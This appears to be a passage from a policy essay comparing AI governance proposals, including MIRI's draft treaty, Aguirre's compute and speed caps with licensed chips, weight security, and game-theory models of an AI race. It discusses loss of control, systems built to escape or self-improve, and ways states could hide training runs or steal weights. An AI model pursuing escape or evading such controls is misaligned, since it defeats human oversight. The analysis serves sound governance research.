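The stricter one is the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, who work on MIRI's technical governance team. It would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips there and continue running existing models.

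American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. If the United States and China jointly decided to inspect a country suspected of hiding a site, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Whistleblowers could get asylum. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage a forbidden project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force.

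The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and think governments could track a significant fraction of the leading ones.

None of the treaty's articles requires developers to protect their weights from theft. Better security for AI projects appears only in an appendix, among the steps governments could take before the treaty. The treaty would also create some new copies of model weights, because its technical body could demand the finished model from any training run it monitors. That body would need good security too, although the models it received would be much weaker than today's best.

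Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used at the time. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His cap is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, but he admits that, unless a limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would therefore also subject the most autonomous, general and capable systems to licensing and strict legal liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

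Aguirre would also cap an AI system's speed at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s by his rough conversion. Weight security sets no such limit, so a developer with perfectly guarded weights could still run a huge number of copies as a single automated research team. Aguirre's cap would restrict how much computation that team could do in a day.

National laws would set both limits, and the chips would help enforce them. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, letting a regulator confirm the chip's location and control which other chips it can connect to. A chip could also stop working after a licensed number of operations until the regulator renewed the licence. Aguirre thinks only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate, because so few make the relevant hardware. The United States and China would first have to decide independently not to build superintelligence,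 and then agree on how to check each other.

Aguirre would not restrict AI research in general, but he would forbid some kinds of development, such as systems designed to escape or to improve themselves. Security matters more in his plan than in the MIRI treaty. Developers of the most capable permitted models would have to guarantee their security before building them, and regulators would assume that even closed models will spread unless there is very strong evidence that they won't. He also opposes training a model first and judging its safety afterwards, partly because somebody may leak or steal it in the meantime.

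### How better methods weaken a ceiling

A fixed ceiling allows more capable models every year as methods improve. Suppose that today's largest training run used k times as much compute as the cap permits, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. Developers can then reach today's capability within the cap after:

time in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

If the cap is a tenth of today's largest training run, developers could match that run's capability under the cap after about 25 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or about 15 months if it falls sixfold. The ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty is about a 500th of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, so under the same assumptions it would delay matching that model's capability by three and a half to six years. These figures leave out the treaty's restrictions on research, which are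 meant to slow the fall in compute needed.

Secure weights have the same weakness, but a regulator can at least respond by lowering a cap. In the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

Lowering the cap means monitoring ever smaller clusters. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a monitoring limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. Governments would soon be inspecting ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress.

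This is why their treaty restricts research, even though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions would do for every country what secrecy does for a leading company, but a small group with ordinary hardware could do the restricted research unnoticed.

Without such restrictions, Aguirre's cap would weaken faster. He mentions a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of the most capable models, developers could achieve about as much under his cap after five years as they could today under a cap almost 100 times higher. Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit would not be useful for very long at that rate. He would then tighten it or regulate according to risk and capability, which is close to what Amodei already prefers. Scher and colleagues would also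 like to limit capability directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### Could a country train in secret?

The difficulty of hiding a training run depends mostly on how many chips it needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

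By the treaty proposal's own figures, 1,000 H100s could reach its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a country could break the rule with a cluster that its rivals might never find. However, exceeding the ceiling doesn't by itself produce a dangerous model. The same cluster would need about 16 years to match the compute estimated for Grok 4. Because the ceiling is so low, a country could exceed it by a wide margin and still be far from the frontier, at least with today's methods.

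Exceeding a high ceiling, such as Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP, within a year would take about 32,000 H100s at the same efficiency, and a site that large would be hard to hide. But a high ceiling would leave little margin, because a country could legally train almost to the limit and then cheat only slightly.

Inspectors also have to find out how declared chips are being used. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so one option is to install slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues expect secure chips that governments can monitor remotely to take another two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors on site until then.

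Treaty inspections conflict with weight security. An SL5 site keeps nearly everyone out, but the treaty might require it to admit officials from the country most interested in stealing the model. The treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, but its drafters still list leaked secrets among its risks.

Keeping models secret can also make it harder to agree on restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In the study, slowing down is harder to sustain when the firms hide their capabilities. A developer can guard its weights and still publish test results, but a government that treats the whole project as secret may not allow it to publish them.

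### Can a developer spend its lead on safety?

Developers' plans often assume that weight security protects a lead, which the leader can use to slow down and make its models safe. If this worked well enough, a secure leader could restrain itself and wouldn't need a compute cap.

A developer can't delay for longer than its lead without falling behind. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rival and would normally need a year to build its next major model. It can stop for six months and then resume, or work at two thirds of its normal speed for 18 months. Either way, it finishes at about the same time as its rival. A rival that learns by distilling the developer's models would slow down as well, which could lengthen the possible delay somewhat.

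Many people who worry about loss of control want a delay much longer than six months. Greenblatt has called for years of delay before anyone builds far superhuman AI. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues want to be ready to wait decades. Even the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's favourable version of 2028 would cover only the shortest of these delays.

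A company may also decide not to use its lead. Semafor reported that, under the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is partly reasonable, since a pause might let a less careful company take the lead. But Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If they all followed Anthropic's rule, none might ever be far enough ahead to pause, even if each would gladly stop along with the others.

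Better weight security doesn't solve this problem, because the closest competitors can train their own models. A cap on all of them would, and so would the industry agreement that Amodei now wants. Anthropic's recent delay to pretraining shows some willingness to act alone, though the delay is far shorter than the years Greenblatt discusses.

Governments could make the same choice as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They might do so even with a comfortable lead if they suspected the rival was hiding a better model.

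Widening the lead over China while slowing down, as Amodei proposed in 2026, might also make China less willing to be careful. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) doubts that China would slow down now that its best models are nearly level with American ones. Lawfare is less pessimistic, taking Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy H200 chips as a sign that China does not put winning the race above everything else. Chinese developers had also put more than 700 generative models through a government filing process by the end of 2025, so they are used to some official control before release.

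### A model of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to study when a state would pause out of self-interest. Aguirre co-wrote the paper with other researchers from KU Leuven, FLI and other institutions. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that builds it safely gets a payoff of 1, and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The state with greater capability is more likely to win, but luck also matters. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

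A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state avoids catastrophe if it wins, and r is the chance that its rival does if the rival wins. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the more capable state usually wins (σ = 0.1).

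| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched states | Leader wins 90 per cent of the time if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Both states race when losing control is only half as bad as winning is good, and both pause when it is ten times as bad. When it is three times as bad, evenly matched states would each pause if they trusted the other to do the same. But if one state has a large lead, it pauses whatever the follower does, because it still has about a 67 per cent chance of winning. The follower races, because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

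This is directly relevant to the American plan to slow down while widening the lead. In the middle row, the longer lead makes it feasible for the leader to pause but removes the follower's reason to join. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race and zero if both pause. A longer lead is therefore better than a race, but worse than a joint pause if the states could have agreed on one.

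The model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that pauses may still build superintelligence, and does so without risk, so pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a real moratorium. The model also leaves out theft and security, though security could be added as something that preserves the leader's advantage.

The paper lists other simplifications: each state acts as a single person who chooses once, there are no other competitors, and both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023, citing safety summits and new institutes. But the American officials who spoke against a slowdown in 2026 evidently don't consider the danger great enough to justify a pause.

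*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a gloomier conclusion. It assumes a catastrophe would harm both states no matter which one caused it, so the harm doesn't affect a state's choice between moving first and letting its rival move first. Both states then race because they fear being beaten. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state can reduce it by winning. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether one country's restraint would make the world much safer if the other kept going. If it would not, even a large and well-protected lead does little good without an agreement.

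### What a cap leaves for thieves

The best defence of weight security is that a cap or pause achieves little if someone can steal the most capable existing model. Most caps apply to new training and leave existing weights on the developers' servers. If the United States and China stopped training at a dangerous level, the best models would become more attractive to thieves, because nobody could legally train a replacement. Thieves might also have years to attempt the theft.

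A stolen model would make it much easier to cheat on a compute cap. The MIRI treaty limits the further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, but a thief would have no reason to obey. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of about that size to be hard to find. A country with 1,000 hidden chips would need 16 years to match Grok 4's training compute, but it could steal a model of similar ability and begin modifying it the same week.

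How much weight security matters under a compute cap depends on when the cap begins. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so there would be less worth stealing. If governments wait until a model can do most AI research by itself, a pause without excellent security could be very dangerous. They could order developers to delete the model, but nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

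A compute cap needs weight security, as the reply shows, but secure weights may not be a substitute for a cap, because the developer that trained the model may itself lose control of it.

### Designs that use both

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine weight security against terrorists with the threat of sabotage between great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage would start with spies and cyberattacks and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. They do not propose a numerical compute cap, but they would track AI chips much as governments track nuclear materials.

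A voluntary moratorium seems unlikely to work because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would fear that the other was cheating. The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on promises, and unlike ordinary weight security, it restrains the country in the lead. That country might train more slowly, or let its rivals see what it was doing, to avoid an attack.

The plan's weakness is that nobody has said exactly what would provoke an attack. A government could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or notice a real bid too late. Very strong security would make both errors more likely, because it would hide the project from the rivals meant to watch it. The MIRI treaty also relies on sabotage and military force as a last resort, but it sets out in advance what would justify them. A combination of the two might set an agreed compute ceiling and use deterrence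 to enforce it.

Another approach is to make security a condition for training. Amodei's proposed agency and Aguirre's licences for the most capable permitted models would both work this way. If such a licence also set a fixed ceiling, even a company with excellent security could not build beyond it.

Countries could also introduce the two measures in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first exchange information every year about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. These disclosures would exclude weights and algorithms, so each country could show what it was building without making the model easier to steal. A cap would follow once the two sides had tested ways to verify compliance.

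A pause in frontier training would make good security easier in one respect, because companies could move their best models into the SL5 sites that RAND has proposed for finished models and leave them there. Safety researchers would still need to study the models, sometimes with full access to the weights, so the sites would need secure places for them to work.

A regulator could use Aguirre's licensed chips both to enforce a compute cap and to refuse permission to run a stolen model. This wouldn't work on older chips that lack the necessary features, or against a country that makes its own chips.
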